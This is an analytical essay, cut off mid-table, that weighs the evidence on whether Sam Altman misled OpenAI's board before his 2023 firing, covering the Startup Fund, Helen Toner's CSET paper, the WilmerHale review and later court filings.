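The OpenAI Startup Fund launched in late 2021 to invest in young AI companies. By May 2023 it had $175 million in commitments, and its investments included the video editor Descript and the legal tool Harvey, according to Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024). Altman once called it a "corporate venture fund", which normally means a fund that a company owns and uses to back start-ups. But Altman was the legal owner of this one, not OpenAI or its nonprofit.

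A venture fund is usually a partnership. Limited partners put up most of the money and have little say in how it is spent. A general partner, or GP, picks the investments and normally keeps part of the profits, often about a fifth. Altman was the GP, so he controlled the fund, but its $175 million came from limited partners, including Microsoft. Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024) reported that he had raised the money himself and made the investment decisions.

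On ordinary terms he could have made a great deal. The fund had grown to more than $325 million in gross assets by the time he gave it up, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. If the extra $150 million had all been profit, a fifth of it would have been $30 million. (Some of it may have been new money rather than profit.)

OpenAI said that ordinary terms did not apply. In a statement quoted in Neowin's *The OpenAI Startup Fund is no longer owned and controlled*, the company said the arrangement "involved no personal investment or financial interest from Sam". Altman testified in May 2026 that he never received any money from the fund, Robertson and colleagues reported. That is a narrower claim than the company's, because venture funds often take many years to pay out and a GP can be owed a share long before he receives it. The partnership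 agreement would show whether Altman was owed one. Toner did not allege that he had made money, only that he had not told the board he owned the fund.

### Two explanations for the arrangement

In February 2024, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had wanted to start the fund quickly, and that putting it in Altman's name was the simplest route because of how OpenAI was organised. The spokesperson said the arrangement was always meant to be temporary. At the trial, Altman said he held the position because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and there would have been "adverse tax consequences" if anyone else had held it.

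The two explanations are compatible, since Altman's name may have been the quickest choice because it avoided a tax problem. If so, OpenAI chose him because he had no shares, which is nearly the opposite of the suspicion that he used the fund to get a stake indirectly. But neither explanation shows why he didn't tell the directors, which he could have done in one sentence at a board meeting.

The "temporary" arrangement lasted more than two years. On 29 March 2024, six weeks after Axios published its article, a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission showed that Altman no longer owned or controlled the fund. Ian Hathaway, who had helped manage it since 2021, took over. OpenAI had said in February that it wanted to establish a new board before changing the fund, and the new directors had joined three weeks before the filing. That could explain the timing, although it also looks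 as though publicity forced the change.

### What Altman said about his own interests

Toner's charge of misrepresentation depends on what Altman had told the directors about his finances. She said on the podcast that he kept claiming to be an independent director with "no financial interest in the company". This is her paraphrase, and the claim to be independent is odd because OpenAI did not count its chief executive among the independent directors. She probably meant that he said money could not affect his judgement.

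Even if he said he had "no financial interest in the company", owning the fund would not by itself make that false, because the fund invested in other companies, not in OpenAI. If he also had no right to the fund's profits, he could have made the claim honestly.

Altman did have another interest, though. In 2023 he told the US Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI, and at the trial he admitted to an indirect stake through an investment by Y Combinator, which he used to run, according to Tech Brew. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested that Altman had misled the senators. Altman's lawyers later accused Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". The "no equity" claim is defensible if "equity" means shares in his own name, but a senator who wanted to know whether he would gain from OpenAI's growth would have got the wrong answer. "No financial interest" is a broader claim, and harder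 to reconcile with even a small indirect stake.

### Why the directors needed to know

Even if Altman stood to gain nothing from the fund, he still decided which start-ups got its money while running a company that could be their supplier or competitor. OpenAI's prices, and its decisions about who gets early access to its models, can make a large difference to a small AI company. Directors who knew he controlled the fund could have asked how he kept the two jobs separate.

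Altman testified that he recuses himself from deals with companies in which he has an interest and leaves the decision to the boards involved. That is the right procedure, but it only works if the directors know what his interests are. According to Axios, Musk's lawyers used the trial to draw attention to OpenAI's dealings with three companies in which Altman holds a stake: Stripe, the chip start-up Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. Altman had told the board about Helion, which helps his case because it suggests that he disclosed investments when his own money was in them and may not have thought of the Startup Fund as an interest of his.

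Control of the fund also affected the board's power to dismiss Altman. If the firing had lasted, a former chief executive would have legally owned a fund that carried OpenAI's name and held Microsoft's money. The directors could hardly have planned for that in November 2023 without knowing who owned the fund. Axios asked whether anything in a contract would have stopped him from keeping it, and OpenAI did not answer.

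*This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, Al-Sibai's article about Keach Hagey's book, says that a director heard about the fund by chance in the summer of 2023 and that the board learned only months later that Altman owned it. In TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), the director overheard talk of the fund at a dinner party, which differs slightly from the account in which founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked. The months of delay reflect worse on Altman than the original silence. In 2021 he might not have thought to mention that he owned the fund, but once directors were asking about it, he or his staff should have told them at once.

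Axios established the ownership from federal securities filings, which counts against deliberate concealment, because someone trying to hide an asset does not usually leave it in public records. Still, a director had little reason to check who owned something called the OpenAI Startup Fund.

In their live coverage of the trial, Robertson and colleagues wrote that the board removed Altman "primarily" because he had not been entirely candid about his interests in the fund. This quick summary conflicts with Toner's testimony that there was no single cause. The fund was probably one of the more persuasive items on the directors' list, because Altman's ownership of it is a matter of fact that nobody disputes.

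### "Decoding Intentions"

In October 2023, Toner's employer, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published "Decoding Intentions", a paper she had co-written for policymakers. Its subject is how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. The answer it explores is the costly signal, a statement or action for which the sender pays a price if it fails to follow through. CSET lists four ways to create one:

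- Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test AI models, that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs are built in from the start, as with a large investment in testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due in the future, as when a company agrees to continuing checks on its systems.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them over time. Investment in AI models that are easier to interpret is one example.

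Two of the paper's three case studies cover military AI and governments' commitments to democratic values. The third, on companies that release large language models, caused the trouble. In it, Toner and her co-authors wrote that Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable one. They said this showed that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT "appeared to spur", and they classed the delay as an installment cost.

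An OpenAI director had put her name to a paper that praised a competitor for its restraint and linked OpenAI's best-known product to corner-cutting. Altman was unhappy about it. In the transcript that Transformer printed, Sidhu, the podcast's host, explained that the paper appeared while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI over the data it used to build its products. A chief executive could reasonably worry that regulators would give extra weight to criticism from one of his own directors.

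Sutskever, who was no defender of Altman by then, reacted similarly, testifying that he thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member. Most directors of an ordinary company would probably agree. But OpenAI's directors owed their duty to a mission of benefiting humanity, and a researcher who could never say that a competitor had behaved more carefully would do little for that mission. The better criticism of Toner is that she could have warned her colleagues about the passage or left that case study to her co-authors.

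Whether Toner deserved to stay on the board is a separate question from whether Altman was honest in trying to remove her. She said on the podcast that the problem "had nothing to do with the substance of this paper" and that the press had overplayed it. Altman was entitled to want her gone and to tell the other directors so, but she objected to how he went about it.

### What Altman told Sutskever

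According to Robertson and colleagues' summary of the testimony, Altman told Sutskever that another board member had suggested Toner should resign, but that member said she had not. The summary does not name her, but by October 2023 the only women on the board were Toner and Tasha McCauley.

| Source | Account | How the person knew |
|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources, December 2023 | Altman left a "misleading perception" that another director thought Toner should leave | Not stated |
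| Toner, May 2024 | Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board | From the other directors |
| McCauley, as reported at the trial | She had never suggested that Toner resign | She knew what she had said |
| Sutskever, October 2025 | He discussed Toner's departure with Altman and at one point supported it | He took part in the conversation |
| Altman, reported in the press | His approach was "ham-fisted" but not manipulative | He knew what he had said and meant |

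The Journal's wording is milder than Toner's because it allows that Altman left a misleading perception without saying anything false. If McCauley had complained about the paper and Altman told Sutskever that she was unhappy about it too, Sutskever might have concluded that she wanted Toner out. In Toner's version, Altman must have attributed to McCauley an opinion he knew she had not expressed. Toner also spoke of "other board members", while the specific accounts identify only one director who heard the false statement.

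We would need the exact words to tell which version is right, and Sutskever is the person best placed to supply them. But when OpenAI's lawyer asked him about the conversation two years later, he said he did not remember the specifics. His memory was presumably fresher when the directors compared notes in the autumn of 2023. The courtroom report gives McCauley's denial second-hand.

Even so, the directors could check this incident more easily than any of the others. Sutskever knew what Altman had told him and McCauley knew what she had said, so the two directors could test the claim by talking to each other. To find out whether the DSB had approved a feature of GPT-4, they needed somebody inside the company to tell them. An honest mistake is also less likely here, because Altman might have misunderstood a technical decision in the safety reviews but needed no expertise to know whether McCauley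 had told him that Toner should go.

According to an early press account summarised by The Decoder, Altman reportedly saw the discussions as a "very normal and healthy boardroom debate" and thought that some directors lacked experience. Calling it "ham-fisted" was an admission that he handled the matter badly, but does not explain how a view McCauley denied holding came to be attributed to her. At the trial he said, "I feel badly for the misunderstandings" with the board, which could include this incident, though the remark does not mention it.

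### The votes

McCauley's opinion mattered because Altman may have needed her vote. If removing Toner took a simple majority of all six board members, he needed four votes. He could expect his own and Brockman's, and Sutskever was at one point in favour. Toner was unlikely to vote against herself, so the fourth would have to come from McCauley or D'Angelo. Telling Sutskever that McCauley agreed would have made the removal look almost settled. It would also have helped if the plan was to persuade Toner to resign, because a director is more likely to agree to resign if she thinks most of her colleagues want her to.

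The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted days after the firing, argued that the paper was a pretext for removing Toner. With her gone, Altman would have had a temporary majority and could have used it to appoint directors who agreed with him, until the only body that oversaw him was permanently on his side. If Sutskever was loyal, the remaining five directors would have split three to two in Altman's favor. The argument is weaker as evidence of Altman's motives, because three directors had left earlier in 2023, and a chief executive intent on controlling the board might have been expected to fill those seats with allies while he still had the votes. Gwern answered that the directors could not agree on replacements because everyone understood what was at stake.

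Altman had also tried in April to get D'Angelo to step down, so within about seven months he had sought to remove two of the three remaining independent directors. Both disputes involved Anthropic, whose models D'Angelo's company used and whose caution Toner praised. This can equally be read as a genuine and consistent worry about directors who helped a competitor or as a convenient objection to the directors who were giving him the most trouble. The false statement about McCauley, if Altman made it, favours the second reading, because he would not have needed to invent support for removing Toner if he had a good argument for it.

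### Toner's personal stake

A sceptic can fairly point out that Toner voted to dismiss Altman while he was trying to get rid of her. She lost her seat anyway and acquired what Fortune called a "less-than-flattering rap online". By the time she gave the podcast interview, proof that Altman was a liar would have repaired her reputation.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, hinted at another conflict of interest. In questioning Sutskever, she brought out that Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation linked to Holden Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. This connection is weak evidence of a motive. Toner's willingness to consider the merger with Anthropic is stronger evidence, though the talks came after the firing. She testified that she thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

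Toner's grievance gives readers a reason to discount her choice of words, particularly "lying", and her confidence about Altman's motives. It gives them much less reason to doubt that the incident happened. By her account, the directors were already discussing whether to fire Altman when he tried to remove her, so the quarrel cannot have started those discussions, though it may have hardened her view. She also could not have invented the conversation between Altman and Sutskever without help from Sutskever, who thought her paper was close to inappropriate and had supported her departure.

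The other three directors who voted for the firing were not neutral either. D'Angelo and Sutskever had their own quarrels with Altman, and McCauley had learned that he was citing her in support of something she said she had never suggested. Any director whom a chief executive misleads will have a grievance against him, so excluding everyone with a grievance would leave almost nobody to testify about being misled. A witness with no quarrel with Altman would help, as would a message from October 2023 in which he described McCauley's view.

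## The WilmerHale review

The law firm WilmerHale was well placed to look for such a witness or message. Between December 2023 and March 2024, it examined Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, with access to company documents and people on both sides. OpenAI published only a short summary. According to the summary, WilmerHale accepted the old directors' account of why they had fired Altman and criticised how they had done it. The summary does not establish whether he had misled them.

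### How the review came about

The directors who resigned in November 2023 had demanded an independent inquiry into Altman's conduct, according to Mint's *Why was Sam Altman fired by OpenAI in 2023?* The new board assigned the inquiry to a Special Committee chaired by Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. The two men interviewed "several leading law firms" before choosing Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023) reported.

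Sahni, a former federal prosecutor in Manhattan, was about to become WilmerHale's managing partner. The firm also had a reputation to repair. Three days before OpenAI announced that it had hired WilmerHale, two university presidents whom the firm had coached gave widely criticised testimony to Congress, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023).

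In its announcement of 8 March 2024, OpenAI described WilmerHale's remit as "the events concerning" the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. The company added that WilmerHale had evaluated management and governance issues that had reached the old board, and others that the firm itself identified. The review's scope therefore probably extended beyond a few days in November to the incidents Toner later described.

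WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, the old board's advisers and other witnesses. A document in such a review may be a single email, so 30,000 is less impressive than it sounds. The interviews mattered more, because until Musk's lawyers began taking depositions, nobody outside OpenAI had questioned so many of the people involved. But a law firm working for a company can't force former employees to talk. OpenAI wrote that "many" employees and both current and former directors had cooperated, and did not list anyone who refused.

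### Why the board acted

OpenAI's account of the findings is only about 200 words long. It begins with WilmerHale's finding that a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the directors led to the firing. The phrase leaves open who was at fault, because trust can break down when one person lies or when the other becomes too suspicious.

In their public statement of 17 November 2023, the directors wrote that Altman was not consistently candid with them and that this had hindered their work. WilmerHale compared the statement with what it had learned about their decision, and concluded that it "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales".

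WilmerHale, which had no part in the decision to fire Altman, therefore concluded that the directors had given their real reasons and had no hidden ones like those the press had suggested. The finding also counters the suspicion that Toner invented the charge of dishonesty in 2024 to excuse a failed dismissal, since she and her colleagues had made the charge on the day they fired him.

But the finding does not establish that the directors were right. If a shopkeeper says she fired a cashier because he was stealing from the till, an investigator could confirm that this was her honest reason without counting the money. The finding is narrower still because the directors wrote that they had "concluded" that Altman was not consistently candid, so even a complete endorsement of the statement confirms only that they had reached this conclusion.

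The finding still gives Toner some indirect support. If WilmerHale had decided that the accusation was baseless, it would have been odd to call the statement accurate without also rejecting the accusation. It would have been odder for the Special Committee, which wanted to keep Altman, to leave that conclusion out of the summary.

In the 17 November statement, the directors claimed a "deliberative review process", which fits badly with WilmerHale's other findings that they had acted on an "abridged timeframe" and "without a full inquiry". The two descriptions could both be true if the directors deliberated at length among themselves but asked few questions of anyone else, which is roughly what Sutskever later described. More likely, WilmerHale was endorsing only their decision and reasons, not their description of the process.

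### Product safety and safety processes

WilmerHale found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". It also ruled out concerns about the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and the company's statements to investors, customers or business partners. Taylor and Summers later cited this finding in their reply to Toner and McCauley.

That list leaves out what Altman told the directors, although that was their main complaint. WilmerHale's finding would conflict with McCauley's testimony about the three incidents involving safety reviews if "product safety" covered everything to do with safety. There is no conflict if the term means only whether OpenAI's products were dangerous, and Toner had conceded that narrower finding to the Wall Street Journal the day before OpenAI hired WilmerHale.

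Even on the broader reading, a finding about the directors' motives cannot establish whether they had received false information. Whether Altman was right that the DSB had approved three additions to GPT-4 depends on what the panel had decided by the time he spoke, not on what the directors thought a year later. He could have been right or wrong about the approvals whether they fired him solely over that claim or solely over the quarrel about Toner's paper.

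WilmerHale's finding about "OpenAI's finances" rules out a dispute about the company's own money, but it does not address Altman's silence about owning the Startup Fund.

### "Did not mandate removal"

WilmerHale found that the old board had "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that "his conduct did not mandate removal".

That leaves a very wide range of possible conduct. Little short of serious fraud or theft would force a board to dismiss a chief executive, and he could mislead his directors several times without reaching that point. WilmerHale could have found that Altman lied to the board and still concluded that his conduct did not mandate removal, unless it thought any such lie required dismissal. The summary does not explain what WilmerHale thought would mandate removal. Boards do sometimes forgive a lie, and this board had good reason to after seeing what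 happened when its predecessor dismissed Altman.

The press had trouble with this distinction. The Japan Times (2024) began a report by saying that Altman had been "cleared of any wrongdoing that would have mandated being fired". The full phrase is defensible, but a reader who stopped after "wrongdoing" would take away a finding that WilmerHale did not make. Mint later quoted a person close to the matter as saying that the review "did not conclude that Sam was a George Washington cherry tree of integrity". (In the legend, the young Washington admits to damaging his father's tree because he cannot tell a lie.) The source is anonymous, but the remark is consistent with the published wording.

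After hearing WilmerHale's findings, the Special Committee of OpenAI's board expressed its "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman and recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire them. OpenAI published this praise next to WilmerHale's conclusions, so readers could easily mistake the directors' opinion for the law firm's.

### How the board acted

WilmerHale criticised the old directors for acting hastily, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns. Later testimony supports this finding better than it supports the review's other findings. Toner acknowledged under oath that Altman had no chance to give his side, and Sutskever admitted that he had not checked much of his memo with the people it described. Khaleej Times reported that Murati testified she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

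The firm was kinder about the directors' intentions, finding that they had expected the dismissal to ease "internal management challenges" and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. The mention of management problems fits what Murati and Sutskever had been telling the directors that autumn. The finding also suggests that the directors misjudged the staff's loyalty to Altman and did not set out to wreck OpenAI, as some employees suspected they had.

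Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* that some trial witnesses blamed the ouster on bad legal advice to the board, while outside experts thought poor governance was a more likely cause. WilmerHale had interviewed the old board's advisers and may well have learned what they recommended, but OpenAI's summary doesn't mention their advice.

The board could have been right even though it acted in a hurry. But WilmerHale could hear both sides, so its opinion on whether Altman had misled the directors would have been more reliable than their own.

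### What the summary leaves out

| Question | Answer in OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|
| Did the directors give their real reasons on 17 November? | Yes |
| Did they have the power to dismiss Altman? | Yes |
| Did his conduct require them to? | No |
| Did they let him respond first? | No |
| Had he been candid with them? | None |
| Had the DSB approved all three additions to GPT-4? | None |
| Did he know about Microsoft's test in India? | None |
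| What had OpenAI's lawyers told him about reviewing GPT-4 Turbo? | None |
| Should he have told the directors that he owned the Startup Fund? | None |
| Did he misstate McCauley's opinion of Toner? | None |

WilmerHale could easily have answered several of these questions, since DSB decisions are dated and OpenAI's general counsel could have explained what he told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo. The answers might also have shown whether OpenAI had skipped a review as well as misreported one. NDTV's *Pattern Of Lying*, a summary of the New Yorker investigation, reported that some GPT-4 features went live without full approval. The article is imprecise in places, and wrongly calls the additions to GPT-4 "safety features". But if it is right about the missing approvals, the incident was more serious than a false assurance to the directors.

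The summary also omits Sutskever's 52-page memo, which WilmerHale's review of issues raised with the old board should have included. But Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email, so the firm may not have had a copy.

On the same day, OpenAI announced that the new board had strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. The directors may have doubted that Altman's disclosures had been adequate and that staff felt free to criticise him, although companies also adopt such measures after almost any scandal because they look responsible. The board also created several committees, including one on mission and strategy, but OpenAI did not say in the announcement how the DSB's decisions would reach the directors.

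Even the reforms were not fully public. In a letter to Altman on 8 May 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote that it understood the new board had created an audit committee to review directors' and officers' conflicts of interest, including Altman's. The House committee complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the details.

### How independent was it?

Altman was not on the board during the review, but he had helped choose the people who oversaw it. According to NDTV, after his dismissal he wrote to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposing a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo with himself as chief executive, "and then Bret handles the investigation". Those three became the board, and Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation.

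People under investigation do not normally suggest who should investigate them, and the public did not know in March 2024 that Altman had done so. His message can also be read innocently. OpenAI needed new directors within days, somebody had to propose names, and the employees' letter had already suggested Taylor. Altman may have been telling Nadella only where the negotiations were heading. The departing directors also accepted the settlement that gave Taylor his seat.

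The committee's own position was a bigger problem, because Altman had been back at work since November. If WilmerHale had found that his conduct required removal, Taylor and Summers would have had to dismiss a man whose first dismissal had led nearly all the staff to threaten to leave. They had reason to dread that whether or not they were his friends. They were also judging his rehiring, which was part of the same settlement as their own appointments.

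Outside lawyers disagreed about the purpose of the review before WilmerHale reported its findings. James Park, a law professor at UCLA, told Bloomberg Law that it would help the new board make credible decisions. Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, said it felt "more like a showpiece" meant to restore the confidence of investors and employees. They could both have been right, since a showpiece reassures people only if they think the investigators did their work properly. When the results came out, Fortune (2024) described the board as "attempting to close the door on a tumultuous chapter".

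The best evidence that the review was independent is that some of its findings helped Altman's accusers. It concluded that the 17 November statement was accurate and that the old directors had acted within their powers. A committee interested only in vindicating Altman is unlikely to have published those conclusions. WilmerHale also didn't accuse the directors of bad faith, though many employees and investors would probably have welcomed it.

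The firm also spoke to its witnesses soon after the events. By October 2025, Sutskever could no longer remember the specifics of his conversation with Altman about Toner's departure, but in early 2024 the conversation was only a few months old. If he and the other participants cooperated, WilmerHale may have heard better evidence on some of these incidents than the jury did two years later.

### Privilege and the missing report

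Under attorney-client privilege, a client can refuse to disclose confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that boards like law-firm investigations because privilege protects the problems they uncover from disclosure. The privilege belongs to the client, so OpenAI decides how much of WilmerHale's work to reveal.

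Privilege does not protect the underlying facts. An opponent in a lawsuit can still demand an email that Altman sent in 2022, even if a lawyer read it in 2024. In July 2025, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to give Musk documents about the firing, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). That October, Judge Gonzalez Rogers upheld another of his orders, requiring Sutskever to produce his memo about Brockman. She wrote in the order, quoted by MLex (2025), that the directors had reviewed that memo before they fired Altman. The public has learned far more about the firing from Musk's lawsuit than from the WilmerHale review.

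For more than two years it was unclear whether WilmerHale had written a report. Bloomberg Law called this a key question in December 2023. OpenAI's announcement said that the firm "briefed the Special Committee several times", which suggests conversations but does not rule out a document. As late as February 2026, PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not made "the report" public, wording that assumes one existed.

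Two months later Tech Brew, summarizing the New Yorker investigation, reported that the inquiry had produced no written report. Mint, working from the same investigation, wrote only that OpenAI had not published one, but agreed that WilmerHale had given its findings in oral briefings. The New Yorker's Ronan Farrow said in an interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, "They kept it out of writing," and added that he had confirmed the findings were given orally.

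All three accounts come from one piece of reporting, so they do not corroborate one another. They are still probably right, because they fit OpenAI's own word "briefed" and Farrow said he had checked. Even so, there may be written records, because lawyers who interview dozens of people take notes. Those notes may include what Altman and the directors said about each incident.

Farrow contrasted the review with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which led to published reports of hundreds of pages. He said many legal experts found it extraordinary that the OpenAI review produced no written report. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. Enron and WorldCom were listed companies whose accounting frauds ruined shareholders, and nobody had accused Altman of anything similar. De Bretteville had said before the review was finished that publicising an internal investigation is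 generally not in a company's interest. A full report might also have identified employees who had criticised Altman, and it would have given Musk's lawyers a great deal of material.

These are good reasons not to publish a report, but weaker reasons not to write one. The board could have kept a privileged report confidential. Without a written report, directors who joined OpenAI later would have to rely on what Taylor, Summers or the lawyers remembered of WilmerHale's findings, much as the old independent directors had relied on Altman.

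Park had warned that secrecy might make OpenAI look as if it had "something to hide". The silence about individual incidents counts slightly against Altman. If WilmerHale had concluded that he told the directors the truth about safety reviews, the committee would have had an obvious reason to announce it. But the silence is weak evidence that he lied. WilmerHale may have reached no conclusion about individual incidents, since the committee mainly needed to know whether it could keep him. OpenAI may also have worried about legal privilege, because a company that reveals the helpful parts of its lawyers' advice can lose the right to withhold the rest.

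### The review in court

Musk's lawyers raised a version of that last problem in February 2026, when they asked the judge to keep the review from the jury. According to PYMNTS, they argued that OpenAI planned to present a one-sided summary while limiting their ability to examine the review's scope or independence. They also feared that jurors would defer to a famous law firm instead of weighing the facts.

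Judge Gonzalez Rogers largely agreed in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 25 March 2026). She allowed witnesses to testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, but not that "a prominent law firm conducted an independent investigation upon which OpenAI relied". She also saw no basis for admitting OpenAI's press release about the results or the accompanying board resolutions. She wrote that OpenAI could not "bolster its position" by describing the investigation, because that would require a mini-trial on it.

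The judge was applying ordinary rules about second-hand evidence to both sides, not ruling that the review was biased or wrong. In the same order, she kept the jury from hearing that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had not objected to OpenAI's restructuring, partly because nobody from their offices would be there for cross-examination. She also ruled against Musk by excluding the deposition passages that quoted or responded to a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's removal.

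Her concern about the review also applies outside the courtroom. Nobody can question WilmerHale about how it weighed the evidence, so anyone who treats the summary as proof that Altman was or was not honest is relying on the firm's reputation for a conclusion it did not publish. The jury heard Altman and several of his accusers testify under oath, but AP's *OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jurors deliberated for less than two hours and decided that Musk had missed the filing deadline. They therefore never had to decide whether Altman had misled his board.

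## OpenAI's answers, from 2024 to the 2026 trial

OpenAI could not tell the jury about the WilmerHale review, but its public answer to Toner in May 2024 had relied mainly on it. The company had a serious case. The old directors, including Toner and McCauley, had asked Bret Taylor and Larry Summers to join the new board. The two men first commissioned the review from WilmerHale, a prestigious law firm, which took what they called "ample input" from both women. They then decided that Altman should stay, and after six months of almost daily contact with the company they had no complaints about him. Nearly all the staff, most of whom knew his work better than a part-time director could, had wanted him back. Toner was recalling, without documents, events in which she had lost her seat.

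The new board had heard both sides and seen the documents, so an outsider who knew only this much might reasonably have sided with it. But Taylor and Summers were asking readers to trust their judgement, and the exact scope of their denial matters.

### Taylor's statement to the podcast

Bilawal Sidhu read out a statement from Taylor at the end of his interview with Toner. According to the text Transformer printed, Taylor was "disappointed" that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He cited the review's finding about why the old board had acted, and said that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement and the board's resignation. He ended by saying that the company wanted to move forward.

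The finding ruled out product safety and several business matters as reasons for the firing, but Toner had not claimed that they were. She had complained about what Altman told the directors, so Taylor did not answer any of her four examples.

His figure for the staff is accurate, since nearly 670 signatures from 700 employees is just under 96%. It is also relevant to Toner's statement that the directors had thought a new chief executive would be best "for OpenAI as an organization". Employees are good judges of whether a company would be better off without its head, and OpenAI's disagreed with her.

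Hardly any of the employees who asked for Altman's return had been at the board's meetings or read its emails, so they could not judge whether he had told the directors the truth. Taylor stressed that the 95% who asked for it included senior leadership, but those leaders included Murati and Sutskever, who had supplied much of the case against Altman.

### The reply in the Economist

The Economist published a longer reply by Taylor and Summers on 30 May 2024. They wrote, "We do not accept the claims made by Ms Toner and Ms McCauley" about events at OpenAI. This denial was broader than anything in the podcast statement, but they did not specify which claims were false. Of Toner's four examples, they discussed only the launch of ChatGPT in any detail. They defended it as a "research project" but did not dispute that the directors had heard nothing beforehand.

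They also wrote that the review had "rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated Mr Altman's replacement". OpenAI's published summary of the review contains no such finding. In support, they quoted the finding that the old board's decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", but that finding is about the directors' motives, so their claim doesn't follow from it. Whether a safety concern required Altman's removal depends on what he had done, including anything the directors had not found out.

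Another WilmerHale finding, that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", supports Taylor and Summers better. If none of his conduct required removal, then neither did anything he did about safety reviews. On that reading they were right, but they had not ruled out that he misled the board about a review.

Toner called it "totally impossible" for a board to work with a chief executive whose word it could not trust, and so came close to saying that the directors had no choice. The two sides did disagree about that. But she gave the loss of trust as the reason, so a finding about safety concerns does not address her argument.

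The change from "product safety" to "any kind of AI safety concern" is harder to defend. The broader phrase appears to reject a complaint that Altman misreported the safety process, which the narrower one left open. Perhaps WilmerHale told Taylor and Summers in private that it had examined the claims about the Deployment Safety Board and found no merit in them, but then they had a much better answer to Toner than the one they published. More likely, they overstated the public summary while paraphrasing it, since they introduced their quotation from it with "In fact".

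### "Highly forthcoming"

Taylor and Summers responded to the charge that Altman had created "a toxic culture of lying" by writing that in six months they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues and consistently collegial with his management team", Business Insider reported in *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024).

This is first-hand evidence from two experienced people who knew what Altman's previous board had accused him of and had reason to watch for it. But it concerns a different period and a different board. Altman had just lost his job for a lack of candour, and lawyers began to review his conduct soon after he regained it, so he had good reason to be candid for a while. He could have been open with Taylor in 2024 even if he had misled Toner in 2022.

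Six months is also a short time to discover that someone is withholding information. The previous directors took about two years to learn who owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and for most of that time they could have sincerely said they knew of no problem with it. Taylor and Summers could vouch for Altman's openness only on the issues they had heard about.

The new directors' praise for how Altman treated colleagues is relevant to what Murati and Sutskever had told the old board. Toner said on the podcast that the two executives had used the phrase "psychological abuse". Since the firing, the new directors had seen no sign that Altman treated his managers badly. But Murati had taken years to bring her complaints to the old board, and people who had seen its attempt to remove Altman fail might have been even slower to complain to the new one.

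### Were the issues settled?

The remaining charge was that Toner kept returning to "issues that were thoroughly examined" by the review. A company does have a legitimate interest in ending an argument, and OpenAI's directors would have less time for other work if they had to reopen the dismissal every time a former colleague gave an interview.

That is a good reason for the board to refuse another inquiry, but not for the public to stop listening to Toner, because an investigation settles a dispute only for people who can see its findings. She and McCauley had complained in their Economist article that OpenAI had not made the review's report available to "employees, the press or the public". Both had given evidence to WilmerHale, but that did not oblige them to accept an unpublished conclusion.

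Taylor and Summers responded more fully to the other half of that article, the argument that AI companies cannot regulate themselves. They agreed that AI needs effective regulation and said OpenAI had held talks with government officials, according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). They also pointed to a new safety committee and to OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the White House. Both are forms of self-governance, which Toner and McCauley had said would give way under commercial pressure. OpenAI had set up the committee shortly after dissolving the team that studied the long-term risks of its models.

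The reply persuaded few people who already distrusted Altman. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, doubted that Taylor and Summers had written it in good faith. His better point was that the old directors had agreed to give up their seats and let Altman return when the alternative was the loss of the company, which suggests that they had never wanted to destroy it. It does not show that they were right about Altman, but it makes it harder to dismiss Toner as someone who wished OpenAI ill.

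### Denials in the court filings

OpenAI had to be more specific once Musk sued. A defendant in an American civil case must admit each allegation in the complaint, deny it, or state that they lack the knowledge to do either. OpenAI, Altman and Brockman filed a joint response in April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Several of its paragraphs addressed the same subjects as Toner's interview.

| Musk's allegation | Response | What the response leaves open |
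|---|---|---|
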